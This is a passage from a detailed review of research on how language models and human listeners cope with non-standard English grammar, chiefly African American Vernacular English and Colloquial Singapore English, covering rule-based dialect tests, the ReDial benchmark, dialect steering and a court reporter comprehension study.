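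| Rule | Example | Rating | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| unmarked regular past (132) | ordered → order | A in CSE | tested, no significant loss |
| missing third-person -s (170) | speaks → speak | B in CSE, always applied in AAVE | tested because of AAVE, no significant loss |
| missing possessive -s (77) | cousin's bike → cousin bike | always applied in AAVE | tested, no significant loss |
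| regularised past (128) | caught → catched | B in CSE | not tested on account of CSE |
| participle as past (131) | saw → seen | absent in CSE | not tested on account of CSE |

Lim and Ansaldo rated the missing third-person -s a B in eWAVE's *Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish)/Invariant present tense forms due to zero marking*. That rule would not have entered the test through CSE alone, but Multi-VALUE always applies it in AAVE. The last two rules could still have entered the test through one of the other varieties, and if so, they too produced no significant loss.

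A rule without a statistically significant effect may still lower accuracy. The copula rule changed 5,911 questions, and judging by its p-value, a loss of about 0.4 points would have been significant. A rule for third-person -s that changed a similar number of questions could therefore lower accuracy by 0.3 points without appearing in the list, but probably not by 1 point. For rules that change only a few hundred questions, larger losses could go undetected.

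These figures allow an estimate of how much of the dialect gap is due to inflection. For CSE, 13 rules have significant losses that add up to about 3.0 points over all questions, close to the three models' average loss of about 2.7 points on fully converted CSE. Optional plural marking contributes 0.14 points, or about one-twentieth. For AAVE, the four rules with significant losses account for 0.4 of the 1.4 points lost, and none of them changes an inflection in the usual sense. The remaining 1.0 point must come from rules that apply only some of the time, rules with small effects, or combinations of rules. Inflection could be part of it, but no published figure shows how much.

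Non-standard inflection probably causes few extra wrong answers because of the type of question. A constructed example such as "Which gas do plant absorb?" has only one sensible reading, and its answer options are in Standard English. Verb tense also hardly matters in most science and general knowledge questions. A missing ending could matter much more in a translation, or in a question about whether someone has already taken their medicine.

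### What the regression adds

Pan and colleagues also ran a logistic regression on 535,239 answers to dialect questions. For each of eWAVE's grammatical categories, it estimates how the odds of a correct answer change when a question contains a rule from that category, controlling for the model, the question set and whether the model had answered the original question correctly.

A coefficient b multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^b. If a model would otherwise answer a question correctly 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. A tense and aspect rule, with a coefficient of −0.157, reduces them to 4 × e^(−0.157) = 3.42, or a probability of 77.4%.

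| Category | Coefficient | Fall from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbial subordination | −0.193 | 3.3 points |
| Tense and aspect | −0.157 | 2.6 points |
| Pronouns | −0.148 | 2.5 points |
| Relativisation | −0.143 | 2.4 points |
| Agreement | −0.122 | 2.0 points |
| Noun phrases | −0.104 | 1.7 points |
| Verb morphology | −0.103 | 1.7 points |
| Adverbs and prepositions | −0.036 | 0.6 points |

The regression links tense, agreement and verb morphology to clearly lower scores. This does not necessarily contradict the rule-by-rule test, because eWAVE's categories mix inflections with other changes. Pan and colleagues link the agreement coefficient to existential "it" and the missing copula. Tense and aspect includes "finish" as a marker of completion, which lowered scores by 1.94 points on its own, and verb morphology includes the "give" passive. The regression cannot separate the effect of "speak"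 for "speaks" from the effects of these other changes.

A more basic problem is that the regression may not have properly controlled for how hard each question was, because the variable for having answered the original question correctly may have been miscoded. Its coefficient is only 0.30, which would multiply the odds of a correct dialect answer by 1.35. The published accuracy figures imply a far larger effect. In AAVE, GPT-4o-mini kept 95% of the BoolQ answers it had got right in Standard English, but answered only about 20% of the others correctly. Those are odds of 19 and 0.25, a ratio of about 76, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 4.3. The same question can also appear up to 18 times, once for each model and dialect, and the researchers report no adjustment for this, so the very small p-values probably overstate the certainty.

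### Rules in combination

A question in Colloquial Singapore English can drop a preposition, drop a copula and add "one" at the same time. Pan and colleagues tested these three rules separately and together on questions where all three apply. They reported results for all such questions and for those that models first answered correctly in Standard English.

| Rules applied | Loss, all 4,452 questions | Loss, 3,623 first answered correctly |
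|---|---|---|
| Missing preposition | 0.49 | 2.79 |
| Missing copula before a noun | 0.34 | 2.95 |
| Relativiser "one" | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Preposition and copula | 1.44 | 4.72 |
| Preposition and "one" | 1.10 | 4.25 |
| All three | 2.00 | 5.77 |
| Sum of the three single losses | 1.21 | 8.25 |

Across all questions, the three rules together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects (2.00 against 1.21), while on the subset they do less (5.77 against 8.25). The researchers conclude that the rules interact, but they don't explain why the direction reverses.

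The selection effect may explain this. With only the preposition rule, the models lost about 101 answers on the subset, but the net loss over all questions was about 22, so they must have gained about 79 outside the subset. Most of the apparent loss on the subset therefore comes from unstable answers, which change in both directions. An unstable answer may flip under any of the three rules, so adding the separate losses can count the same question up to three times. The figures for all questions are more reliable, and suggest that each extra change makes a question somewhat harder to recover. This is also a reason for caution about the estimate of one-twentieth for plural marking, because a missing -s that does little harm alone might do more in a sentence that also lacks its preposition and copula. Nobody has checked this, because none of the three rules in this test is an inflection.

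### Models that nobody has tested this way

Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini are small models from 2023 and 2024, and Pan and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to newer, larger or more expensive models. There appears to be no published test of how individual grammar rules affect question answering in models released in 2026 or in reasoning models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which gives them a chance to work out an unusual sentence first.

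None of these 2026 studies isolates the effect of a single grammar rule on a language model's answers. The test of GPT-5.6-terra on email archives, described earlier, changed several grammatical features at once in both altered versions. *DialectLLM* found that models struggled more to identify a dialect and to choose a reply when dialogues contained dialect grammar, and that larger models generally did better, but it added the grammatical features as a group. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) isolates the missing copula, but in speech recognition, where a system transcribes a sentence instead of answering it.

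In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) report feature-by-feature results for recognising AAVE grammar. They asked models whether each of five features occurred in 100 five-turn excerpts from the CORAAL interviews. Their F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms, unlike SQuAD's F1, which measures word overlap. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.36 without reasoning and 0.76 with it on the missing third-person -s, and about 0.8 either way on "was" with a plural subject.

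Without reasoning, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini were wrong about more than three-quarters of the excerpts they flagged as missing an -s. Only 17 turns in the sample contain the feature, and the annotations come from one linguist who does not speak AAVE. The models date from April 2025. The gain from reasoning in this task may not carry over to question answering, because a model can answer a question that contains "she like" without being able to say which ending is missing.

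## Questions and conversations in speakers' own words, 2025-2026

Most large language models lose more accuracy on AAVE written by people than on AAVE generated by rules. The main evidence comes from 1,216 reasoning and coding prompts that AAVE speakers rewrote in their own words. On average, 13 models solved 59.7% of the prompts in Standard English and 52.9% in AAVE. Some of this gap probably comes from phrasing and from changes in how the models set out their answers, and the researchers give no separate figure for inflection. Tests on interviews and tweets show that models recognise much of AAVE's grammar but seldom write it. There is less evidence of this kind on CSE.

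### ReDial

Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite prompts from seven existing test sets for *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The resulting test set, ReDial (Reasoning with Dialect Queries), has 314 coding problems, 362 logic questions, 300 maths word problems and 240 planning problems. Each planning problem lists the steps of a task and how long each takes, and the goal is to find the shortest total time.

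The rewriters had to make each prompt sound natural to AAVE speakers without changing numbers, names or anything else that affects the answer. A second AAVE speaker checked each rewrite for naturalness. People who don't speak AAVE then checked the content, and GPT-4o did a final screen. The correct answers stay the same, so a program can score responses to both versions.

One maths problem is about how much money a boy named John still needs for a school trip. The AAVE version has "How much money John be missin' if he got $50", followed by "the trip cost $300". The only change of inflection is "cost" for "costs". John is short of money only once, so "be" does not fit the habitual meaning described earlier, and another AAVE speaker might have written the sentence differently.

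Lin and colleagues ran the tests between September and December 2024, first with the plain prompt and then with an added instruction to think step by step. They skipped the second run for o1, which already reasons before answering. The table shows, for seven of the 13 models, the percentage of prompts each one solved.

| Model | Standard English | AAVE | Change | Change with step-by-step instruction |
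|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | −2.6 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | −5.5 | −5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | −11.6 | −4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | −6.4 | −4.9 |
| Phi-3 Small | 53.0 | 42.1 | −10.9 | −11.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8 | 27.4 | −11.4 | −8.6 |

The loss was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B. Averaged over all 13 models, scores fell from 63.2% to 56.3% on coding, from 62.2% to 56.4% on logic, from 76.8% to 70.6% on maths and from 30.2% to 21.2% on planning. (The paper's summary tables swap the labels for logic and maths. These figures follow its appendix.)

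### How much of the gap is dialect

Most of GPT-4o's large loss comes from planning problems. With the plain prompt, it solved 188 of the 240 in Standard English and 75 in AAVE, a drop of 113 that makes up four-fifths of its net loss of 141 answers. On the other 976 prompts, its accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points. When GPT-4o was told to think step by step, the planning loss shrank to about 24 answers.

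If GPT-4o had misunderstood the AAVE wording, it would not have recovered so easily. The plain AAVE prompts may have led it to answer immediately, while the Standard English ones led it to work through the steps. Llama 3.1 70B showed the reverse effect on GSM8K, one of the two sets of maths problems, solving 68.0% in Standard English and 92.0% in AAVE. Telling it to think step by step raised the Standard English score to 86.7%, so it probably answered the original Standard English prompts hastily. Both cases show that rewording a prompt can change how a model answers, regardless of whether it understands the dialect.

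Some of the errors Lin and colleagues examined are plainer misreadings. GPT-4o treated "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general remark instead of an instruction for naming the function. A test that calls the function by that name will then fail even if the code works. In a question about a series of books and films, irrelevant numbers distracted GPT-4o when the question was in AAVE but not when it was in Standard English.

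The rewriter seems to have caused at least one error. In a maths problem about boxes of gingerbread and apple pie, the seller sold 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday. In the AAVE version, the seller then sells "15 more boxes of apple pie" on Sunday. GPT-4o reached a contradiction, and Lin and colleagues blame the model for treating 15 as a difference between the two days, although that is what "15 more" means. The rewriter probably added "more" to a plain count of 15 boxes. One faulty item doesn't show how common such mistakes are. Each prompt had only one rewriter and one AAVE-speaking checker.

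ReDial's AAVE coding prompts also add remarks such as "feel me?" and explain the examples at greater length. Without an informal Standard English rewrite as a control, it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from a chatty style that could occur in any variety of English.

### Why the rules give smaller losses

Lin and colleagues also converted the Standard English prompts with Multi-VALUE's rules, applying none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the possible changes. The five models they tested generally scored lower as the share rose. Even with every change applied, scores dropped less than on the human rewrites for every model except Phi-3 Mini.

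This seems to conflict with the CoQA results, where the rules overstated the loss on Indian English by about 30% to 40%. However, the CoQA checkers started from the rules' output and corrected it, while the ReDial rewriters started from Standard English and could change any phrase.

The speakers changed many phrases. Lin and colleagues found that the five pieces of text that best distinguish the two versions are the apostrophe, "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". "Up" comes from wordings such as "wrap it up" for "encode the answer", which no grammar rule would produce. The frequency of these distinguishing pieces in a prompt had a correlation of −0.32 with GPT-4o's loss, compared with −0.26 for a list of 12 well-known AAVE words, including "finna" and "ain't". Both correlations are modest, and neither list includes missing endings.

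Unfamiliar text does not fully explain the lower scores on AAVE either. Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity, the measure of surprise used earlier, was 9.4 on the Standard English prompts and 17.5 on the AAVE ones. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the Standard English prompts until their perplexity was higher than that of the AAVE prompts. Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium still did worse on AAVE than on misspelled text with about the same perplexity.

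### Rewriting the prompt into Standard English first

Lin and colleagues tried to fix this by telling models to rephrase prompts from both halves of ReDial in Standard English before answering them. Scores generally rose, but AAVE prompts with the instruction still did worse than Standard English prompts without it. The replies also became longer, so AAVE speakers who pay by the amount of text would pay more and still get worse answers than Standard English speakers.

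Scores rose even on prompts already in Standard English, so removing dialect cannot be the only benefit. Restating a problem probably helps in the same way as thinking step by step. A fair measure of what rewriting does for dialect would be the gap that remains when the dialect and Standard English versions both get the rewriting instruction.

Rewriting also makes any misreading permanent, such as the loss of habitual "be" in the front-desk question. The privacy policy test described earlier does not show how often this would happen with questions in people's own words, because its questions came from Multi-VALUE.

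### Recognising AAVE grammar in interviews

De Timmerman and colleagues used unaltered speech from CORAAL interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker, because people may shift towards Standard English with strangers. They sampled 100 passages of six turns each from 48 such interviews. The first of two tasks was to read five turns and identify five grammatical features. The table gives the F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

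| Feature | Is it inflection? | Passages that contain it | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing third-person -s | yes | 14 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| "Is" or "was" with a plural subject | yes | 28 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Habitual "be" | no, an auxiliary | 12 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Missing copula | no, a missing word | 30 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
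| Multiple negation | no | 11 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

All three set-ups handled "we was" about equally well, perhaps because the unusual word appears in the text. A missing -s leaves no such word to detect, which may explain the many false alarms noted earlier. A system that used such a detector to decide who speaks AAVE would mislabel a great many Standard English sentences.

De Timmerman and colleagues then told each model that it had raised too many false alarms and had it write its own instructions. Gemini with reasoning rose from 0.76 to 0.90 on the missing -s, and from 0.84 to 0.91 on average. The warning came from errors on the same 100 passages, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

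The annotations also show how sparse these features are in real talk. Of the 100 passages, 37 contained none of the five features, and only 14 of the 500 turns had habitual "be". The ReDial question about John, by contrast, has four differences from Standard English in one sentence. ReDial's losses therefore probably overstate what a speaker would see in an ordinary exchange, at least where the losses come from grammar.

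### Writing the next turn

In the second task the same models wrote the sixth turn of each passage. The prompt gave the five earlier turns, named the next speaker and summarised in one line what that person said next, without mentioning dialect. Each set-up wrote 50 versions per passage, 15,000 turns in all, and an older classifier trained on CORAAL searched them for the five features.

The classifier found at least one feature in 14% of the real sixth turns, compared with 7.5% for GPT-4.1 mini, 7.1% for Gemini without reasoning and 5.0% for Gemini with reasoning. Gemini with reasoning was the best of the models at recognising AAVE but wrote the least of it. De Timmerman and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning relies on maths, logic and code, which people mostly write in standardised English.

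The comparison uses only 100 real turns, so the true rate behind the 14% could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 22%. The one-line summaries were in Standard English, which may have pushed the models towards it. The task is uninformative about the missing -s. The feature was rare in the models' turns, but the classifier rarely found it in the real turns either, and in the first task it had missed 8 of the 14 passages that contained one.

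The linguist who had annotated the passages also compared 200 pairs of generated turns for how naturally they continued the conversation. The linguist preferred GPT-4.1 mini's turn in about three-quarters of its comparisons with either version of Gemini. Its turns were longer, and the linguist preferred the longer turn 72% of the time overall, so length may explain much of the result.

### Sentiment labels on tweets

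*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses a larger sample of AAVE, 17,479 tweets from an existing collection of posts by probable African American users. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash translate each tweet into Standard English and then back into AAVE, and named the set REAL-AAE. Three AAVE speakers on the research team judged whether the meaning had survived in 2,000 examples. All three gave the same verdict on 91.3% of them, which doesn't mean that 91.3% of the translations were accurate.

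Six open models labelled the tweets and their translations as positive, negative or neutral. Two versions of the same tweet should get the same label, but the labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs.

Dialect probably explains little of the highest figures, because Llama 3.1 70B and a DeepSeek-R1 model often changed their label even between the original tweet and its AAVE back-translation. The second column below estimates the share of tweets that kept the same label across these two AAVE versions. This is the share with the same label on all three versions, divided by the share of tweets with matching AAVE labels whose Standard English version also matched. The estimate is rough because the divisor comes from a smaller sample that the speakers had judged natural.

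| Model | Same label in AAVE and Standard English | Same label in both AAVE versions (estimate) | Chose the Standard English continuation after AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 97% | 37% |
| Phi-4 14B | 81% | 95% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 80% | 92% | 57% |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 78% | 96% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 49% | 52% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 53% | 55% |

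For the first four models, switching to Standard English lowers agreement by 12 to 18 points more than switching to a second AAVE version does. For the last two, the difference is only about 3 and 6 points, so most of their disagreement is instability that any rewording would bring out. None of the figures shows which version received the right label.

### Continuing a sentence in the same dialect

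The table's last column comes from a second test. The researchers cut each tweet in two, showed a model the first part and offered two endings, one in AAVE and one in Standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

After an AAVE beginning, four of the six models chose the Standard English ending more than half the time, DeepSeek was evenly split, and Gemma leaned towards AAVE. These results varied with the test setup, however. When the researchers cut the tweets at the midpoint instead of at a change of topic, Phi-4's choice of the AAVE ending rose from 40% to 60%. They attribute this to awkward joins, where an ending from the parallel sentence repeats or skips a word. Gemma chose the AAVE ending 63% of the time in the main test but 43% of the time on a separate set of 2,000 pairs.

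The researchers therefore rely more on probabilities. For all six models, the Standard English ending was more predictable than the AAVE one, even after an AAVE beginning. This comparison is also confounded, because people wrote the AAVE endings, with the slang and odd spellings of Twitter, while a language model wrote the Standard English ones. Machine-written text tends to be easy for other models to predict. It would be fairer to compare the Standard English endings with the back-translated AAVE endings, which are also machine-written.

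The researchers sorted the tweets into four groups to see which forms go with the strongest lean towards Standard English. Clause-level constructions, above all double negatives such as "ain't nobody", had the highest score in every model. Markers before the verb, as in "she done finished", came next. Auxiliaries such as "finna" and "we was" and aspect markers such as habitual "be" had smaller effects. "We was", the clearest case of inflection in the published examples, is therefore in one of the weaker groups. Double negatives also did more harm than the bare present verb in the 2022 tests with VALUE's rules.

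### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal state while it runs, without retraining it. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers fed a model the AAVE and Standard English versions of 7,000 beginnings, subtracted one list from the other and averaged the differences. The average, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that points from Standard English towards AAVE. When the model writes, they add a multiple of it at four layers:

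h′ = h + β × w × v

where h is the layer's original state, β sets the overall strength and w gives more weight to the layers that matter more. To choose those layers, they scrambled the model's input at the AAVE words, restored one layer's original state at a time and kept the four whose restoration did most to bring back the AAVE ending.

Steering raised the share of AAVE endings chosen after AAVE beginnings by 18 to 24 points, to between 50% and 66%. Ordinary fine-tuning on matching text raised it by 6 to 12 points. Steering changed the share of Standard English endings chosen after Standard English beginnings by less than 3 points, and scores on general knowledge and maths tests by at most 2.5 points. Agreement between sentiment labels rose by 4 to 14 points. AAVE speakers who didn't know which text was which judged the steered continuations closer to the dialect 73% of the time and the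 unsteered ones 10% of the time. They also called the unsteered text exaggerated more often (35% against 5%). The steering direction may capture more than dialect, since it also separates human tweets from machine translations. The researchers did not test whether steering helps a model answer questions in AAVE.

### Misreading a dialect and declining to write it

In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) argue that models increasingly understand dialect but neglect to reply in it, using Standard English instead. They study Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They assume, rather than show, that models now understand dialect, and their own scores qualify that assumption. Before any extra training, their three small models scored 10 to 12 points lower on rule-generated AAVE versions of a standard set of language tasks than on the originals.

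Painter and colleagues trained the models further on 20 million tokens of English from 18 regions, then on replies that Multi-VALUE had converted into one target variety. In blind comparisons, annotators judged the retrained Llama model more dialectal than the ordinary one 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English. For Australian English they did so 48% of the time, no better than chance. Annotators and a model judge found the text least dialectal when it came from the training method that produced the most eWAVE features. Feature counts are therefore a poor measure of whether text sounds like a dialect, which is also a reason for caution about the counts in the next-turn task.

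It is less clear whether a model should write in a user's dialect than whether it should understand it. The linguists who worked on *DialectLLM*, all native speakers of the varieties they judged, thought that models should avoid up to 90% of a dialect's grammatical features in their replies. The study covered nine varieties, but not AAVE or CSE. Models also tend to write AAVE badly, with ungrammatical forms and stereotypes, according to earlier studies summarised in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026).

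The case for matching the dialect is stronger when a model edits or completes the user's own words than when it answers a question. Someone who types "we was" in a message to a friend has not asked for "we were". A chatbot that answers a tax question in Standard English doesn't change the user's words, though it does need to understand them. The evidence on how well models understand dialect verbs is still incomplete. When Deas and colleagues had older models fill in hidden phrases, AAVE's added difficulty over Standard English was greatest for verb phrases, where AAVE marks tense and aspect in its own way.

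### Questions in Colloquial Singapore English

For CSE, the closest counterpart to these tests uses speech. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Singlish Understanding*, annotated the largest corpus of spoken CSE for four tasks: transcribing speech, answering questions about it, summarising conversations and answering questions about how people speak. They released a human-verified test set and trained a model, SingAudioLLM, which did 10% to 30% better than other models that take audio as input and than systems that transcribe the speech and pass the text to a language model.

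Those scores combine two sources of error, because a system may misrecognize Singaporean-accented speech or misinterpret its grammar. The interviews described earlier also showed that speakers often drop the final t or d that marks the past tense, so the inflection can disappear along with the sound. Scoring the same questions on correct transcripts would separate the two sources of error.

*Stylistic Evolution and LLM Neutrality in Singlish Language* (2026) tests whether models can write CSE on request. The prompts asked for Singlish by name and had models continue a chat that opens "Eh bro, you going out later or not?" Unlike the CORAAL task, it doesn't test whether models would write in a dialect unprompted. It also doesn't test whether they understand what a Singaporean asks.

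GPT-5.6-terra's small loss, described earlier, was on written CSE questions generated by rules. ReDial suggests that such tests can underestimate the loss, since people change phrasing that the rules leave alone. The translation errors on Singaporean text messages also suggest this. ReDial's prompts and answers are public, so Singaporeans could rewrite the same 1,216 prompts in CSE, and researchers could compare the losses on AAVE and CSE item by item. Rewriting each prompt in informal Standard English as well would add a control that ReDial lacks.

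## Whether human readers and listeners understand non-standard inflections

In the abstract of *Mind Your Inflections!*, the 2020 paper on Base-Inflection Encoding, Tan and colleagues write that human comprehension is "usually unimpaired" by non-standard inflections. The paper they cite for this did not test comprehension, and experiments that did have mixed results. Court reporters in Philadelphia wrongly paraphrased two-thirds of the AAVE sentences they heard, although most of the grammatical differences from Standard English in those sentences were not inflectional. AAVE-speaking children solved fewer maths problems when the wording included the Standard English -s. Tan and colleagues' claim is most plausible for typed sentences in which only an agreement ending differs, and least plausible where an ending is the only sign of when something happened.

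### What the cited paper measured

Tan and colleagues argue that people correct or ignore non-standard inflections, so language systems should be equally robust to them. They support the claim about people by citing Foster and Wigglesworth's *Capturing Accuracy in Second Language Performance* (2016), a paper about scoring learners' English.

Researchers often score a learner's accuracy as the share of clauses without any error, which treats a clause with one minor error the same as an unintelligible one. Foster and Wigglesworth proposed a weighted score. A rater divides the learner's essay or transcript into clauses, scores each clause by its worst error, and averages the scores.

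| Class | Typical errors | Effect on meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | none | none | 1.00 |
| Level one | minor, such as a missing third-person -s | intact | 0.80 |
| Level two | verb tense, word choice, word order | recoverable, not always obvious | 0.50 |
| Level three | very serious | only partly recoverable | 0.10 |

One advanced student's essay had 31 accurate clauses and 8 at level one, so its score was

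(31 × 1.00 + 8 × 0.80) / 39 = 0.96

In Foster and Wigglesworth's scheme, the rater decides whether an error leaves the meaning of a clause intact. They did not ask readers what any clause meant, so the harmlessness of a missing -s is a scoring rule, not a finding. In a separate study that used the scheme, two researchers agreed on more than 90% of clauses. They disagreed most often about whether a clause belonged in level one, where errors leave the meaning intact, or level two, where they don't. Oka (2021), in *Reliability and Optimal Designs for Measuring Accuracy in L2 Writing*, calls the scheme's descriptions vague and open to multiple interpretations.

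Even as expert opinion, the paper supports only half of the claim. Foster and Wigglesworth say that the third-person -s adds nothing to meaning, but they put errors of verb tense at level two, where a reader may have to work out what the writer meant. Errors can also combine to obscure meaning. Foster and Wigglesworth describe one learner's clause, "their mum see the childs a big map", as almost unintelligible. It has two non-standard inflections and one wrong word ("see" for "show").

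The scheme also concerns learners. A rater applying it would probably mark "They seen it" as a tense error, although "seen" is an ordinary past form for many AAVE speakers and another speaker would understand it at once.

### How people rated the Morpheus sentences

The Morpheus paper adds support from crowd workers' ratings. Tan and colleagues drew 130 altered sentences from SQuAD and 130 from the translation test set, using only those that had lowered a model's score by more than 50 F1 points or more than 15 BLEU points. For each sentence, three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers chose who could have written it and rated how likely it was to mean the same as the original. The researchers also collected ratings from native speakers of US English, whom they selected with a questionnaire and a fluency test.

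The table gives the percentage of ratings in each category.

| Rating | SQuAD, any worker | SQuAD, native US speakers | News, any worker | News, native US speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A native speaker could have written it | 22.8 | 11.6 | 32.6 | 25.6 |
| An experienced second-language speaker | 53.6 | 42.8 | 52.8 | 42.3 |
| A beginner | 17.2 | 31.8 | 10.3 | 23.3 |
| No human | 6.4 | 13.8 | 4.4 | 8.7 |
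| Same meaning at least "somewhat likely" | 92.8 | 84.4 | 94.1 | 89.0 |
| Same meaning "highly likely" | 33.8 | 52.8 | 40.8 | 62.3 |

Raters mostly judged that the meaning was preserved. On SQuAD, native speakers chose "highly likely" more often than the other workers, but they also rated a shared meaning as unlikely more often (16% of the time, against 7%). The high totals depend partly on counting "somewhat likely" as a yes. Without that category, the 93% for SQuAD falls to 70%.

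Native speakers thought that a native speaker could have written only 12% of the SQuAD sentences, and they attributed three-quarters to learners. Because AAVE speakers are native speakers, these ratings give little support to the claim that the sentences resemble AAVE. The ratings are inconclusive, though, because a rater who regards AAVE forms as mistakes might also attribute them to a learner. Among the sentences judged implausible, 48% had "is" or "are" changed to "am" or "been".

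None of these ratings measures comprehension, because the workers had the original sentence to compare with. Someone who sees "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" beside "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" only has to decide whether one could be a garbled version of the other. They could rate the meaning as the same even if they wouldn't have understood the altered sentence on its own. The native speakers who checked Multi-VALUE's rules also saw the Standard English original, and they judged grammar, not meaning.

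The workers also routinely finished each judgement in under 20 seconds, faster than the 20 to 25 seconds Tan and colleagues expected. Because the workers were comparing two sentences, these times are weak evidence of how long a reader would need to understand the altered sentence alone.

SQuAD would make it easy to test whether people understand non-standard inflections. Researchers could give people the passage and the altered question, without the original, and score their answers with F1, just as they score a model's. Selecting questions that BERT failed to answer would be useful here, because the test would show directly whether people can answer them.

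### Court reporters and spoken AAVE

The largest direct test of comprehension in this area used speech. Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Testifying While Black*, tested 27 court reporters, about a third of Philadelphia's official pool. These reporters must pass a test of 95% accuracy, based mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges. Jones and Kalbfeld, in a blog post also called *Testifying While Black*, describe the procedure:

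1. Nine native speakers of AAVE from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech.
2. Each reporter heard a sentence twice, at high volume, followed by ten seconds of silence.
3. The reporter transcribed the sentence and then paraphrased it in "classroom English".

The reporters said the sound was better than in court and the voices were like those they hear at work. Accurso's *Court Reporters Likely Fail to Accurately Transcribe Testimony* quotes further figures from the published paper, which complete this table.

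| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Words transcribed correctly | 82.9% on average (58.4% for the worst reporter, 91.2% for the best) |
| Sentences transcribed without an error | 59.5% |
| Transcriptions that changed who, what, when or where | 701 of 2,241 (31%) |
| Correct paraphrases | 33% |

The blog post also says that reporters failed to paraphrase accurately 77% of the time. That contradicts its figure of 33% correct, which matches the other accounts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* (2019) adds that the researchers classed 11% of the transcriptions as gibberish.

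Reporters apparently tended to get a sentence entirely right or get much of it wrong. If 17% of words had been wrong at random, a five-word sentence would have been entirely correct only about 39% of the time (0.829⁵), well below the actual 59.5%.

Very little of this concerns inflection. Jones and Kalbfeld list more than a dozen AAVE features in the sentences, and only one, the missing possessive -s in "his baby mama", is a change of ending. The others include missing copulas, habitual "be", double negatives and "tryna" to express an intention. Jones and colleagues attribute the errors to a combination of grammar, pronunciation and local accents. Some of the published mistakes show how the causes differ, and the last column gives an estimate of whether each would still occur with typed text.

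| What the speaker said | What a reporter wrote | Would typing remove the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| He don't eat meat | He's bindling me | yes, the reporter misheard |
| He a delivery man | he's Larry, man | probably, since the words are clear on the page |
| He don't be in that neighborhood | We going to be in this neighborhood | partly, since a reader could still miss that "be" marks a habit |
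| That cop partner been got transferred | That cop partner, Ben, got transferred | partly, since a reader could still miss that it happened long ago |

Almost no reader would have trouble with the agreement in "He don't eat meat." To understand the last two sentences, readers need to do more than recognize the words. In some cases, reporters transcribed every word correctly but still paraphrased the sentence wrongly. Those cases are the study's best evidence about reading, because the errors came from misunderstanding the grammar rather than mishearing the words.

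Paraphrasing is also harder than understanding, and court reporters do not have to put sentences into classroom English as part of their job. A few reporters paraphrased correctly after getting the transcript wrong. The reporters heard the sentences without the surrounding testimony that would normally help them. The rate of misunderstanding in court could therefore be lower than two-thirds, although the recording conditions were better than those in court.

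### Familiar and unfamiliar listeners

Black reporters, about a quarter of the group, paraphrased better than the others and made fewer grammatical mistakes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but they did not transcribe more accurately. The researchers also tested seven lawyers, three of whom spoke AAVE. The Black lawyers scored much higher than the others. Seven people is too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the idea that familiarity with the dialect matters more than transcription training.

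Race is only a rough guide to familiarity with African American Vernacular English. Jones and Kalbfeld report that Black court reporters often said they "don't speak like that", and suggest that neighbourhood and attitudes to the dialect explain why these reporters transcribed it no better than others did. One white reporter understood the stressed "been" in "been got transferred" every time.

Having time to study a sentence doesn't guarantee understanding either. In 2007 a federal appeals judge listened to a recording of an emergency call and argued in a dissenting opinion that "he finna shoot me" could be about the present or the past. "Finna" comes from "fixing to" and means "about to". AAVE speakers can drop "is" but not "was", so the sentence can only mean that he is about to shoot. The judge had consulted Urban Dictionary, a website where users write the definitions. The judge was misled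 by a missing "is", which is a word and not an inflection, but the mistake was about tense. Jones told the newspaper that a mistake of this kind could change someone's alibi.

### When a verb ending decides the meaning

The court study mixed many features together, but Zachary Maher's doctoral dissertation, *Knowledge and Processing of Morphosyntactic Variation in African American Language* (2023), focuses on subject-verb agreement in four experiments. Maher assumes that listeners usually understand each other well across differences such as "He seem nice" and "He seems nice", and asks how they do so. This assumption is the same claim that Tan and colleagues make, applied to listening.

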